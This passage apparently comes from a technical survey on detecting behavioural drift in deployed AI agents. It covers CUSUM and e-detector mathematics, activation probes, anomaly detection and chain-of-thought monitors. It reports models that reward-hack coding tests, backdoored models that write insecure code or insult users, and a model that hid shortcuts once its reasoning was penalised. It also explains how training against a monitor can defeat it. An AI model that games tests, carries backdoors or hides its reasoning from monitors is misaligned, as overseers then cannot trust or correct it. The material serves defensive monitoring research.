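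This study does measure time to detection. With Qwen, the monitor caught 78 of the 81 drifts, with an average delay of 0 to 0.83 steps, depending on the area. The labels are too imprecise to support delays given to hundredths of a step, because when another language model marked the start of the drift in a sample of trajectories, it picked the same step as the original label only 63 per cent of the time. Sudden drift in response to an injected instruction is probably also easier to date than a gradual change.

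Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when there are many tickets. Qwen's version raised false alarms in 2 of the 80 proper trajectories, which would mean 25 a day at a company that closes 1,000 tickets a day. GPT-4o's version raised none, but 80 trajectories are too few to rule out a rate as high as 3.7 per cent, or 37 a day.

The remaining 87 trajectories are more relevant to the support agent. In each, an agent appeared to make progress but left requirements unmet, relied on weak evidence or carried on after finishing. The monitor with GPT-4o caught 30 of 31 cases in computer use, where the screen often shows whether a task is complete. It caught 1 of 26 in financial analysis and 1 of 30 in hospital records. He and colleagues conclude that no monitor can reliably detect such failures from the task and the agent's steps alone if the environment does not reveal whether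 the task is complete.

A support transcript may not reveal this either, because a ticket can close in the same way whether or not the fix worked.

The monitor also resets for each task, whereas a product change happens between tickets. To detect such a change, the company would need a second change detector that tracks either the average score across tickets or the share of tickets that trigger an alarm. That detector would still work only if the product change affected the scores.

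### Comparing two versions of a model

The support agent's behaviour can also change when the company updates its model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests for this by asking two versions of a model the same questions. A *disposition* is a stable tendency, such as accepting human oversight or declining to seek power that a task doesn't require. The test for each of these two tendencies uses 30 questions in six wordings, and another language model classifies the answers. Drift is the difference between the two versions' shares of aligned answers.

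Kaplan first sampled each model twice to measure how much the results vary when the model has not changed. On the self-interest questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. In typical comparisons, the smallest drift that the test detects 80 per cent of the time ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points. Halving this figure takes four times as many questions.

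To create real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with subtly harmful answers. Because any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, Kaplan compared the results with those of a version trained only on correct answers. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the share of aligned answers about self-interest was 1.2 points lower than in the comparison version, which is within the noise. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, it was 30.4 points lower. When 90 per cent of the training answers were harmful, it was 8.7 points lower even with reasoning on. A company that tests a model with reasoning on, then switches it off to save money, could therefore expose drift that its tests had missed.

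An average over many dispositions can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven dispositions showed no detectable drift, although the self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points.

Kaplan's test compares two versions rather than monitoring a stream, so it has no change point or detection delay. If the company ran it every week at the 5 per cent significance level, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93 per cent. Running it once after each update makes more sense, but this would not detect the product change in the support example, because that change leaves the model as it was.

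### Which signals would move for the support agent

The table shows how the product change would affect each signal, assuming that the company keeps the same model.

| Signal | Customers mention the new feature | Customers write the same messages as before |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and wording of first messages | Moves | Still |
| Frequency of actions and tool calls | Probably moves | Still |
| Errors in predicting what the customer does next | Probably moves | Moves if customers complain or return |
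| Adherence to the stated objective | May stay still | Still unless customers complain |
| Answers to fixed test questions | Still | Still |

In the middle column, the first two signals would change just as much if the agent solved every problem, because unfamiliar inputs aren't necessarily harmful. Adherence to the objective should be a more specific signal, but the agent's replies still look like attempts to help.

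Prediction errors are the most useful of these signals after a hidden change, because they depend on how customers respond to the agent's advice. Suppose 30 per cent of customers with unsolved problems write in again within a week, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The product change raises the share who return from 3.4 to 7.6 per cent. With γ at 500,000 tickets, a CUSUM on returning customers needs about 650 tickets, which arrive in less than a day, plus up to a week for the customers to return, while audits would take a little over three days to detect the change.

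The share of customers who return can still mislead in both directions. It may rise because a popular new feature brings customers back with questions, even though their first problem was solved. And if customers with unsolved problems give up and never write again, it will not rise.

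## Monitoring internal signals

The support company learns of a proxy break from returning customers only after they come back, whereas a signal from inside the agent would be available while the agent was still working on the ticket. Suppose the company runs the model on its own servers and can record what it computes. Many companies can't do this. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitors needing this access can't be used with hosted and third-party models.

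### From activations to a stream

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called *activations*. In a language model, every layer produces a list for each token the model reads or writes, and each list often contains thousands of numbers. A CUSUM, however, needs a single score per ticket.

One way to get a score is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations. The simplest kind gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

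s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. A probe therefore needs examples of whatever it should detect. A distance score needs only normal data. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal activations hardly vary. A monitor can also record the activations before and after the model reads a new piece of text, and score the difference.

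Suppose the company trains a probe that flags half of all unsolved tickets but also 10 per cent of solved ones. When 5 per cent of closed tickets are unsolved, the probe flags 12 per cent of tickets, and nearly four in five of those are solved, so it would be a poor guide to any one ticket. But when the unsolved share rises to 20 per cent, the probe flags 18 per cent. Each flagged ticket therefore adds ln(0.18/0.12) = 0.41 to the CUSUM, and each unflagged one subtracts 0.07. The KL divergence is 0.015 per ticket, so with γ at 500,000 tickets the first-order delay is about 870 tickets, or less than a day, compared with a little over three days for audits.

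The company can also use the score itself instead of a yes-or-no flag. If the scores are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, and their mean rises from m₀ to m₁, each ticket adds

(m₁ − m₀)/σ² × [s − (m₀ + m₁)/2]

Both versions depend on the probe working as well after the product change as before. If the probe flags the newly unsolved tickets no more often than solved ones, the share of flagged tickets stays at 12 per cent and the CUSUM detects nothing.

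### A CoinRun agent that could ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether signals from inside a CoinRun agent could reveal a misplaced coin. The agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, but in the test levels the coin was elsewhere. At any step, the agent could ask a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places, to choose its action. Trinh and colleagues ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin when it asked for help equally often.

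Five of the methods made the agent ask when it seemed unsure what to do, for example when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. The thresholds came from the training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask on about 20 per cent of steps. All five methods got more coins than the agent got alone, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what differed from training.

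Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which fits the smallest possible sphere around normal data and scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw image and barely beat the first five methods. Another used the agent's representation of the image from its second-to-last layer and did better. It triggered requests for help throughout the level, but these had no correlation with the appearance of the coin.

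An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the five methods based on uncertainty and roughly matched the two based on observations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many of them came early, before the agent could make a mistake.

Two controllers were trained directly on the test levels to find out how much better a method could do. At each step, they decided whether the agent or the mentor should act. This would be impossible in a real deployment, because it requires the shifted environment in advance. Both controllers did far better than every other method. The controller that saw the raw image chose the mentor on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the agent's representation, and chose the mentor on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and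 13.4 per cent without it. It had learned to choose the mentor near ledges, where a misjudged jump often carried the agent over the coin.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation does not capture the coin at all. This fits the earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's values, but the evidence is indirect. The second controller did well by detecting ledges, so it may have gained little from using a faint trace of the coin. Training a probe to predict the coin's position from the agent's activations, including those in earlier layers, would test the conclusion more directly. The experiment also covers only one kind of agent in one game.

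### Features that hide a shift

If the agent doesn't represent the variable that separates the proxy from the intended goal, its internal signals may not change when that variable shifts. Moving the coin changes the image, but not the part the agent uses. The internal signals change only later, when the agent reaches the wall and the level doesn't end.

This follows from a general property of the KL divergence, which processing can reduce but never increase. If f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of the agent's inputs before and after the change, and φ is the function that turns inputs into activations, then

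D(φ(f₁)‖φ(f₀)) ≤ D(f₁‖f₀)

where φ(f₀) and φ(f₁) are the resulting distributions of activations. While the model stays the same, its activations therefore can't contain more evidence of a change than its inputs do. They may be easier to use, because a few useful scores can replace a mass of raw text. But if φ discards the coin, the left-hand side can be zero while the right-hand side is large, and the earlier argument about monitoring the wrong stream applies.

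*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) shows how to create such features on purpose. In one example, a robot learns a task from a human's demonstrations. The colours of the table and bowl change slightly after the first third of the demonstrations and change again for the last third. A detector measures how far each new set of features lies from its nearest neighbour and ranks that distance among the others. If nothing has changed, the ranks are evenly spread. A betting process like those in Li's monitor bets that the ranks will become uneven, and large winnings trigger an alarm.

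Majumdar adds the detector's winnings to the training objective, so the network learns to do the task and to keep those winnings low:

average task loss + λ × average winnings

The detector soon picked up the colour change in the raw images and in the features of a conventionally trained network, but it detected no change in the features from Majumdar's method.

Majumdar wanted a robot to ignore the colour of the table so that it would also work on tables of other colours. But it would be harmful for an agent to ignore the position of the coin or whether the company's advice still worked. In the robot example, the ordinary network's features still encoded colour, so ordinary training does not always discard what a task doesn't need. Developers therefore have to test whether an agent has kept the variable that matters.

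### Looking for unusual mechanisms

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for cases in which a model produces its output through unusual internal processes, even if the output looks normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They had trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob".

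The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then scored hard questions with new names of both kinds. The Mahalanobis distance separated Bob questions from Alice questions with an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. On each of the five arithmetic tasks, the best detector scored at least 0.976 on both models. On the other five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the average over all detectors for Llama was between 0.42 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. In three of those five, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little difference to detect, but the detectors also failed in the two where it had.

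On some of the questions, the faulty rule gives the right answer, so Alice and Bob agree, just as a proxy and the intended goal agree in situations that don't distinguish them. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral scored 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where Alice and Bob disagreed. It was detecting which process the model used, whether or not that process led to a mistake. This could provide a warning before any harm occurs, but it can't show when the harm begins.

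Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid measuring distances between activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights at random. For each copy, they record how strongly it still favours the original model's output on the new input, and how well it does on a small set of trusted examples. If the new input and the trusted examples rely on the same machinery, the same nudges should help or hurt both. The score is

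average over trusted examples of Corr(loss on the trusted example, loss on the new output)

where the correlation runs over the altered copies, and a low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In the hardest natural case, a small Gemma model insulted users whose biographies implied they were software engineers. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.98 in this case, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. It scored at least 0.98 in every language-model test, including one where the activations had been deliberately disguised during training. But it needs far more computation than a distance score, so the researchers suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less.

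These methods detect a switch from one mechanism to another, but a proxy can stop tracking the goal without such a switch. The CoinRun agent runs right for the same reasons before and after someone moves the coin, and the support agent closes tickets the same way before and after the product change. Keenan and colleagues require a trusted set in which both the outputs and the mechanisms behind them are sound. If the support company built its set from tickets the agent had solved, the outputs would be fine, but the agent would have produced them by pursuing ticket closure. A ticket that the agent closed without solving after the product change could then closely match the trusted set.

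### Activations before and after new text

An agent can also switch tasks because something it reads contains new instructions. *Get my drift?* (2024) introduced TaskTracker to detect this. The method records the model's activations at the last token across all layers after the model has read only the user's main task. It records them again after the model has also read the accompanying text, such as a web page or an email. A probe then classifies the difference between the two recordings.

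To bring out the model's plans, Copty and colleagues asked it to complete a sentence listing the requests it was about to carry out. They later found that this prompt may not be necessary. They also report that the probes worked on types of attack absent from the probes' training data.

For the support agent, this method could detect a customer's message that told the agent to issue a refund to somebody else. But as Copty and colleagues note, its reference point is the task the agent has just received, not the purpose for which the company deployed it. After the product change, the task is still to deal with the ticket, and the agent has received no competing instruction, so TaskTracker has no change of task to detect.

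### Probes outside their training conditions

A probe can fail even when the model represents what the probe should detect. Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained the probes mostly on short inputs and tested them on long ones, including attacks hidden among whole code repositories. Their work informed the monitoring of Google's deployed Gemini models.

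The simplest probe averaged its score over all tokens. It missed 13.7 per cent of short attacks and 99.1 per cent of long ones, where a few suspicious tokens hardly affected an average over hundreds of thousands. For the same reason, a change detector that pools all its data since the start takes longer to detect a change.

Giving more weight to recent tokens helped with long attacks but caused other errors. One version updated a moving average at each token,

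new average = 0.5 × current score + 0.5 × old average

and used the highest value it reached. It missed only 1.7 per cent of long attacks. But it also flagged 13.6 per cent of harmless long inputs and 75.4 per cent of harmless conversations about security, perhaps because a longer text offers more chances for a brief peak.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Without training on long texts, it missed 3.0 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long inputs. But it missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of the total, to a language model reduced the overall error further.

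Updating the model can also make a probe less reliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and tested them again after the models had changed. After *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, a probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases. After fine-tuning with small add-on sets of weights, it fell that much in 43 to 54 per cent of cases. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes that predicted refusals were fairly stable.

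New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction. A CUSUM on the old probe could therefore raise an alarm when the agent's behaviour had not changed, or miss a real change because the probe no longer responded to it.

Internal signals may still be most useful when the agent is updated, because an update changes the agent itself. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of models' behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and found that shifts in behaviour came with corresponding changes in the internal directions that represent the same concepts. Kaplan's fixed test questions also address updates, and activations could add evidence from ordinary tickets.

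### A monitor prepared before the behaviour appears

Researchers often build a probe from examples of a model misbehaving, but a company has none before the first failure. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a probe that doesn't need them. It used the difference between a model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts on which a deliberately backdoored model would write insecure code from those on which it would not. Anthropic left open whether this would work for a model that had become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. A similar probe that Johnston and colleagues built from true statements and common misconceptions averaged only 0.64 on their Mistral models.

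In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a monitor for one failure, in which a model given programming problems exploits flaws in the testing software to pass without a correct solution. The original model did this in 5 of 1,995 responses. After further training that rewarded passing the tests, it did so in nearly half.

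Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the monitor on texts written by another language model, not on the later model's responses. The texts were examples of exploiting the tests, of considering an exploit and rejecting it, and of solving the problem honestly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fed them through the original model and trained a small network on the resulting activations. At each token, this network compresses the history of activations into 128 numbers, one of which is the score for cheating.

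They then froze the monitor and ran it on 553 responses that the later model had generated itself. The monitor separated cheating tokens from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. A rule that flagged any response with at least 20 high-scoring tokens caught all 278 cheating responses and wrongly flagged 14 of the 275 others. In ten of those 14, a language-model judge found reasoning related to an exploit. The rule's threshold was informed by an inspection of the later model's responses, so the response-level test was not wholly blind.

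If the monitor also wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the original model's responses, the share of flagged responses would rise from about 5 to 51 per cent when the model changed. With γ at 10,000 responses, a CUSUM's first-order detection delay would be about 11 responses.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor to train new models not to cheat, then checked whether it still worked on those models. They replayed the same 553 responses through the new models and scored the resulting activations. This tests whether the monitor recognizes cheating in supplied text, but not whether it would catch cheating in responses the new models generate themselves.

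In the replay, however, the monitor flagged none of the supplied responses by the end of training that had directly penalized a high cheating score. Its AUROC for individual tokens was still above 0.99, so the scores had fallen below the threshold, but cheating tokens still almost always scored higher than other tokens. When training had instead used the monitor's flags to reduce the reward, the monitor still flagged nearly all the cheating responses. A fixed threshold may therefore stop working once training has used the score, even if the score remains informative.

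This is strong evidence that a monitor can recognize an anticipated behaviour across a model update, at least for one model and one kind of cheating. But the model's instructions described the exploits and prohibited them, so it was likely to represent them internally. The support agent has no comparable instruction about leaving problems unsolved, and it may not distinguish satisfied customers from those who have given up.

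### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor another view of how the agent makes decisions, one that is easier to read than activations and needs no probe. If the support agent wrote that a customer would probably stop replying and it could then close the ticket, a reader could identify the learned proxy even before the product changed. A second model could look for such statements in every ticket, and a CUSUM could track how often they occur.

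The signal is useful only while the agent keeps writing down what drives its actions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A monitor that counted mentions of shortcuts would have recorded an improvement, and a CUSUM set to detect an increase would have stayed near zero. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

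Leaving the agent's reasoning out of training removes one incentive to hide a shortcut. It does not help when the support agent is unaware of a change and sincerely reasons that its usual advice should work.

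## Detecting a change whose form is unknown

The CUSUM's short delay depends on knowing how the stream behaves after the change. The support company can learn from its records that 5 per cent of closed tickets normally stay unsolved, but it can't know before a product launch whether that share will rise to 8, 20 or 50 per cent. If it monitors transcripts instead of audits, it may not even know what to measure.

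### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose the designers build a CUSUM for a post-change distribution g, but the true one is f₁. After the change, the average score per observation is

D(f₁‖f₀) − D(f₁‖g)

The first divergence is the evidence a perfect guess would provide, and the second is how much a wrong guess reduces it. If the second is larger, the sum tends to fall after the change, just as it did before. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (2020) states the condition that the true post-change distribution must be closer to the assumed post-change distribution than to the assumed pre-change one.

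Suppose a CUSUM is built to detect a rise in the mean from 0 to 1 in a stream with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 1. It scores each observation x as x − 0.5. If the mean rises only to 0.4, the two divergences are 0.08 and 0.18, so the sum drifts at −0.1 per observation and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of high values. With a threshold of 9.21, false alarms are about 64,000 observations apart. By a standard approximation, the average delay is 19 observations for the rise to 1 and about 245 for the rise to 0.4. A CUSUM built for 0.4, with equally rare false alarms, would need about 94. For a rise to 0.2, the delay is about 2,800 observations with the CUSUM built for 1 and 310 with one built for 0.2.

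A stricter limit on false alarms makes this worse. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, prove that for bounded scores the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm if the drift is positive, with the square of the logarithm if it is zero, and as a power of the mean time if it is negative. The same calculation for the rise to 0.4 gives an exponent of 0.2, so making false alarms ten times rarer eventually multiplies the delay by about 1.6. A correctly designed CUSUM would need only about 29 more observations for the same reduction.

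Some agents save the result of a long chain of reasoning and reuse it until it goes out of date. Some of these agents decide when to discard a saved result by counting successes and failures equally. If such a counter resets at zero, it is a CUSUM. For a result that normally fails 5 per cent of the time, it is the right detector only for a rise to 95 per cent. If the failure rate rises to 25 per cent, the count drifts away from the threshold for discarding the result. Weighting each failure as heavily as seven successes detects that rise in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than equal weights, with false alarms about 160,000 uses apart. In a test on questions whose underlying facts had been edited, counters modelled on two existing systems left about half of 156 outdated results in use at the end, compared with 2 per cent for a likelihood-ratio rule.

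The support company's monitor has the same weakness. If its CUSUM on audits is designed to detect a rise to 20 per cent, the sum drifts downwards whenever the true share of unsolved tickets is below about 11 per cent, and would do so even if that share had doubled.

### Searching or averaging over the possibilities

One remedy is to let the data choose the post-change distribution. The *generalized likelihood ratio* (GLR) test considers every possible starting point and every possible post-change parameter θ, and uses the combination that fits best:

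Gₙ = max over k, θ of Σ ln [f_θ(Xᵢ) / f₀(Xᵢ)], summed from i = k to n

For audits, if a share q of those since the k-th were unsolved, and q is above 5 per cent, the evidence for a change is the number of audits since the k-th times the divergence of q from 5 per cent. In the ten audits used earlier to illustrate the CUSUM, the evidence is greatest for the last four, three of which were unsolved. The statistic is 4 × 1.70 = 6.8, compared with 4.86 for the CUSUM designed to detect a rate of 20 per cent. Part of the difference is overfitting, because the test estimates the 75 per cent rate from the same four results it uses as evidence, and its threshold has to allow for that.

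The GLR test usually can't be computed by updating a single running number. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that its memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the length of the stream. The usual compromise is to consider only a window of recent starting points for the change. The window has to be long enough for evidence of the change to accumulate, which in the standard theory means more than ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀) observations. With γ at 10,000 audits, that is 66 audits for a rise to 20 per cent and about 450 for a rise to 10 per cent. A window of 100 audits is long enough for the larger rise but may miss the smaller one, so the company still has to guess the size of the change to choose a window.

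If the company can list M candidate changes, it can run one CUSUM for each and raise the alarm when any of them crosses the threshold. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2014) gives ln(Mγ) as a sufficient threshold. With three candidates, including the true one, the first-order delay in detecting the rise to 20 per cent increases only from 66 audits to 74, and each CUSUM needs just one number in memory. For a continuous range of changes, the paper's guarantee excludes shifts very close to zero, and the excluded range can shrink only as false alarms become rarer.

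A *mixture* test averages the likelihood ratios over θ, with weights chosen in advance, instead of taking the largest. For a finite list, the company can average the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics. While nothing has changed, each statistic grows by one per audit on average, and so does their average, so γ still works as the threshold. But the true candidate has only part of the weight. With three equal weights, its statistic may have to reach 3γ before the average reaches γ, which would add the same eight audits of delay. Xie and colleagues report that mixtures are asymptotically optimal to first order for practically any choice of weights, but a mixture with little weight near the true change will be slow in practice. With a continuous range of θ, a mixture also generally has no simple update.

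### Designing for the smallest change that matters

A company may not know how large the break will be but still know how large it must be to justify action. Suppose it regards anything up to 5 per cent as normal and wants to detect any rise to 10 per cent or more. The hardest pair to tell apart is then 5 and 10 per cent, called the *least favourable pair*. A robust CUSUM uses this pair in place of the unknown distributions.

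More precisely, the pair's log-likelihood ratio must tend to be lower under the pair's post-change member than under any other post-change distribution, and higher under its pre-change member than under any other pre-change distribution. Any other distribution then makes detection easier. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows that the CUSUM on such a pair solves Lorden's problem for the worst case. This CUSUM keeps the simple update and the false-alarm guarantee.

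The table gives approximate average delays, in audits, for two CUSUMs whose false alarms are both about 200,000 audits apart.

| True share unsolved after the break | Built for 20 per cent | Built for 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 680 | 340 |
| 20 per cent | 63 | 82 |
| 50 per cent | 16 | 25 |

Guessing too low delays detection by 19 audits, about a day's work, when the share rises to 20 per cent, while guessing too high delays it by 340 audits, or 17 days, when the share rises to 10 per cent. The company should therefore design for the smaller break unless each day of a large break does far more harm than a day of a small one.

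The least favourable pair can also reduce the number of audits. Banerjee and Veeravalli use it to decide when to audit, and use a GLR test to decide when to raise the alarm. When a solved ticket takes the robust sum below zero, the company skips audits instead of resetting the sum. It adds a fixed amount for each skipped audit until the sum is back at zero. If that amount is 0.02 and a solved ticket takes the sum from 0 to −0.054, the company skips three audits. Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that skipping audits this way adds at most a constant to the delay. Unlike the Shiryaev version described earlier, the method doesn't need an estimate of how often breaks occur.

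*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) extends the idea to a choice between several kinds of check, with a limit on how often each may be used before the change. The support company might choose between phoning a customer and having its own staff try the advice.

The least favourable pair is obvious for audits, because they involve only one number, which can only go up or down. With many measurements, the company may be unable to find such a pair or show that one exists.

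### When the change has no convenient formula

After a change, a probe's scores might split into two groups, or spread out while keeping the same average, rather than shift from one bell curve to another. If the company has plenty of data from normal operation, it can treat the pre-change distribution as known and make few assumptions about the post-change one.

Lau, Tay and Veeravalli (2018), in *A Binning Approach to Quickest Change Detection with Unknown Post-Change Distribution*, divide the range of a measurement into N bins, each of which normally receives an equal share of the data. They estimate the new share of each bin as

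(count in the bin + R) / (total count + NR)

where the counts begin at the latest likely change point and the constant R keeps the estimate steady while there are few data. The logarithm of the estimated share over the normal share then goes into a CUSUM-like sum. It needs little computing, because each observation updates one count and one sum. A change that moves scores around inside a bin but leaves the bin totals alone is invisible to it. Lau and colleagues prove a lower bound on the mean time to false alarm, but they leave the delay of the fast version as an open problem and estimate it by simulation.

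*Density estimation* uses a smooth curve instead of bins. In *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation* (2023), Liang and Veeravalli fit the curve to the last w observations and use it as the post-change distribution when they score the next one. Since the curve is fixed before the next observation arrives, its likelihood ratio still averages 1 under normal conditions, and a threshold of ln γ keeps the mean time to false alarm at γ or more for any w. The detection delay is more sensitive to w, because a short window gives a poor curve and a long one stays full of pre-change data for some time after the change. Running every window length up to a maximum in parallel avoids having to choose w, but the computation per observation grows with the square of that maximum. Liang and Veeravalli also tested a GLR version, whose computation grows with the cube of the window length.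 *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) also addresses how much past data to use, and proposes mixing several predictions.

Another option is to compare samples directly. Given a measure of similarity, the *maximum mean discrepancy* measures how much more alike observations are within each of two samples than between them. Xie and colleagues describe a monitor that compares the latest block of data with many blocks of normal data and has an accurate formula for its false-alarm threshold. But Liang and Veeravalli note that this and several similar tests lack an explicit guarantee on detection delay.

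Some machine-learning models present a different difficulty. They describe a distribution only up to an unknown constant, or give only the slope of its logarithm, so nobody can compute the likelihood ratio. Moushegian, Wu and colleagues, in *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024), replace each log-likelihood with the *Hyvärinen score*

S(x, p) = ½ |∇ ln p(x)|² + Δ ln p(x)

where ∇ is the slope and Δ adds up the second derivatives. Multiplying p by a constant leaves both unchanged, so the unknown constant drops out. The CUSUM then adds S(x, f₀) − S(x, f₁) for each observation, and its drift depends on the *Fisher divergence*, which compares the slopes of two log-densities, instead of the KL divergence.

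For normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 1, this difference is x − 0.5, the same as the ordinary log-likelihood ratio. A wrong guess therefore does as much damage as before, and Moushegian and colleagues guard against it by using a least favourable pair of distributions, chosen by Fisher divergence. The scores lack the property that makes ln γ a safe threshold for the ordinary CUSUM, so the threshold needs separate analysis. The method also requires smooth, continuous data, so it could apply to an agent's activations but not directly to words.

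### What first-order optimality hides

Many of these methods are *first-order optimal*, as Lorden showed the CUSUM to be. This means the ratio of their detection delay to the smallest possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows. The extra delay can still grow without limit, but more slowly than ln γ. Xie and colleagues distinguish this from second-order optimality, where the extra delay stays below a constant, and third-order optimality, where it approaches zero.

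The difference matters most when a monitor records many measurements at once. For density estimation in d dimensions, Liang and Veeravalli bound the delay by

(ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)) × (1 + C × (ln γ)^(−2s/(4s + d)))

where s measures how smooth the distributions are and C is roughly constant. Take s = 2. With one measurement, the exponent is −0.44, and to halve the correction ln γ must rise by a factor of about 4.8. With 100 measurements, the exponent is −0.037, and ln γ must rise by a factor of 2²⁷, or about 134 million. Starting from γ = 10,000, that means a mean time to false alarm of e to the power of 1.2 billion. The method is still first-order optimal, but no deployment will ever benefit from it.

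This is an upper bound, so a particular change may be easier to find. The general problem is still hard, because the monitor has to estimate the shape of a 100-dimensional distribution from a few dozen observations. This is another reason to reduce an agent's activations to a few scores before monitoring them.

### Betting that something has changed

Except for the robust tests, these methods assume the pre-change distribution is known. An *e-detector* can work with much less information, for example only that no more than 5 per cent of closed tickets normally stay unsolved.

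Imagine a betting game like the one Li used to monitor judges, except that a new bettor arrives with $1 before each audit. Everyone bets on the result, and a bet multiplies their money by

1 + λ(x − 0.05)

where x is 1 if the ticket was unsolved and 0 if it was solved, and λ is again the stake. With λ = 2, an unsolved ticket multiplies the money by 2.9 and a solved one by 0.9. If exactly 5 per cent of tickets are unsolved, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. If fewer are unsolved, the bettors lose money on average.

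Let Mₙ be the total money after n audits. Then

Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) × (1 + λ(Xₙ − 0.05)), with M₀ = 0

Like the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, the total grows by at most one per audit on average while nothing has changed. So for any rule T for stopping the game that doesn't look ahead,

E[M_T] ≤ E[T]

Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as any non-negative statistic that satisfies E[M_T] ≤ E[T] for every stopping rule and every distribution that counts as normal, where T is the time at which the rule stops and M_T is the statistic's value at that time. If the rule is to raise an alarm when the statistic reaches 1/α, then M_T is at least 1/α, so the mean time to false alarm, E[T], is also at least 1/α.

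Here is the game with λ = 2 on the same ten audits as before.

| Audit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total money ($) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 74.9 | 220 |

With a threshold of 100, the alarm would sound at the tenth audit, and false alarms would be guaranteed to be at least 100 audits apart on average. For γ = 10,000 the threshold is 10,000. The first-order delay after a rise to 20 per cent is then about 72 audits, compared with 66 for the CUSUM that is given the new rate.

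With λ = 3.16 the multipliers are 4 and 0.84, which are the likelihood ratios for a rise to 20 per cent, and the game becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Choosing λ therefore amounts to guessing the size of the change. One can try several values at once by averaging their e-detectors, because the average is also an e-detector. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of values needed depends on the threshold and the gap between the normal and changed distributions.

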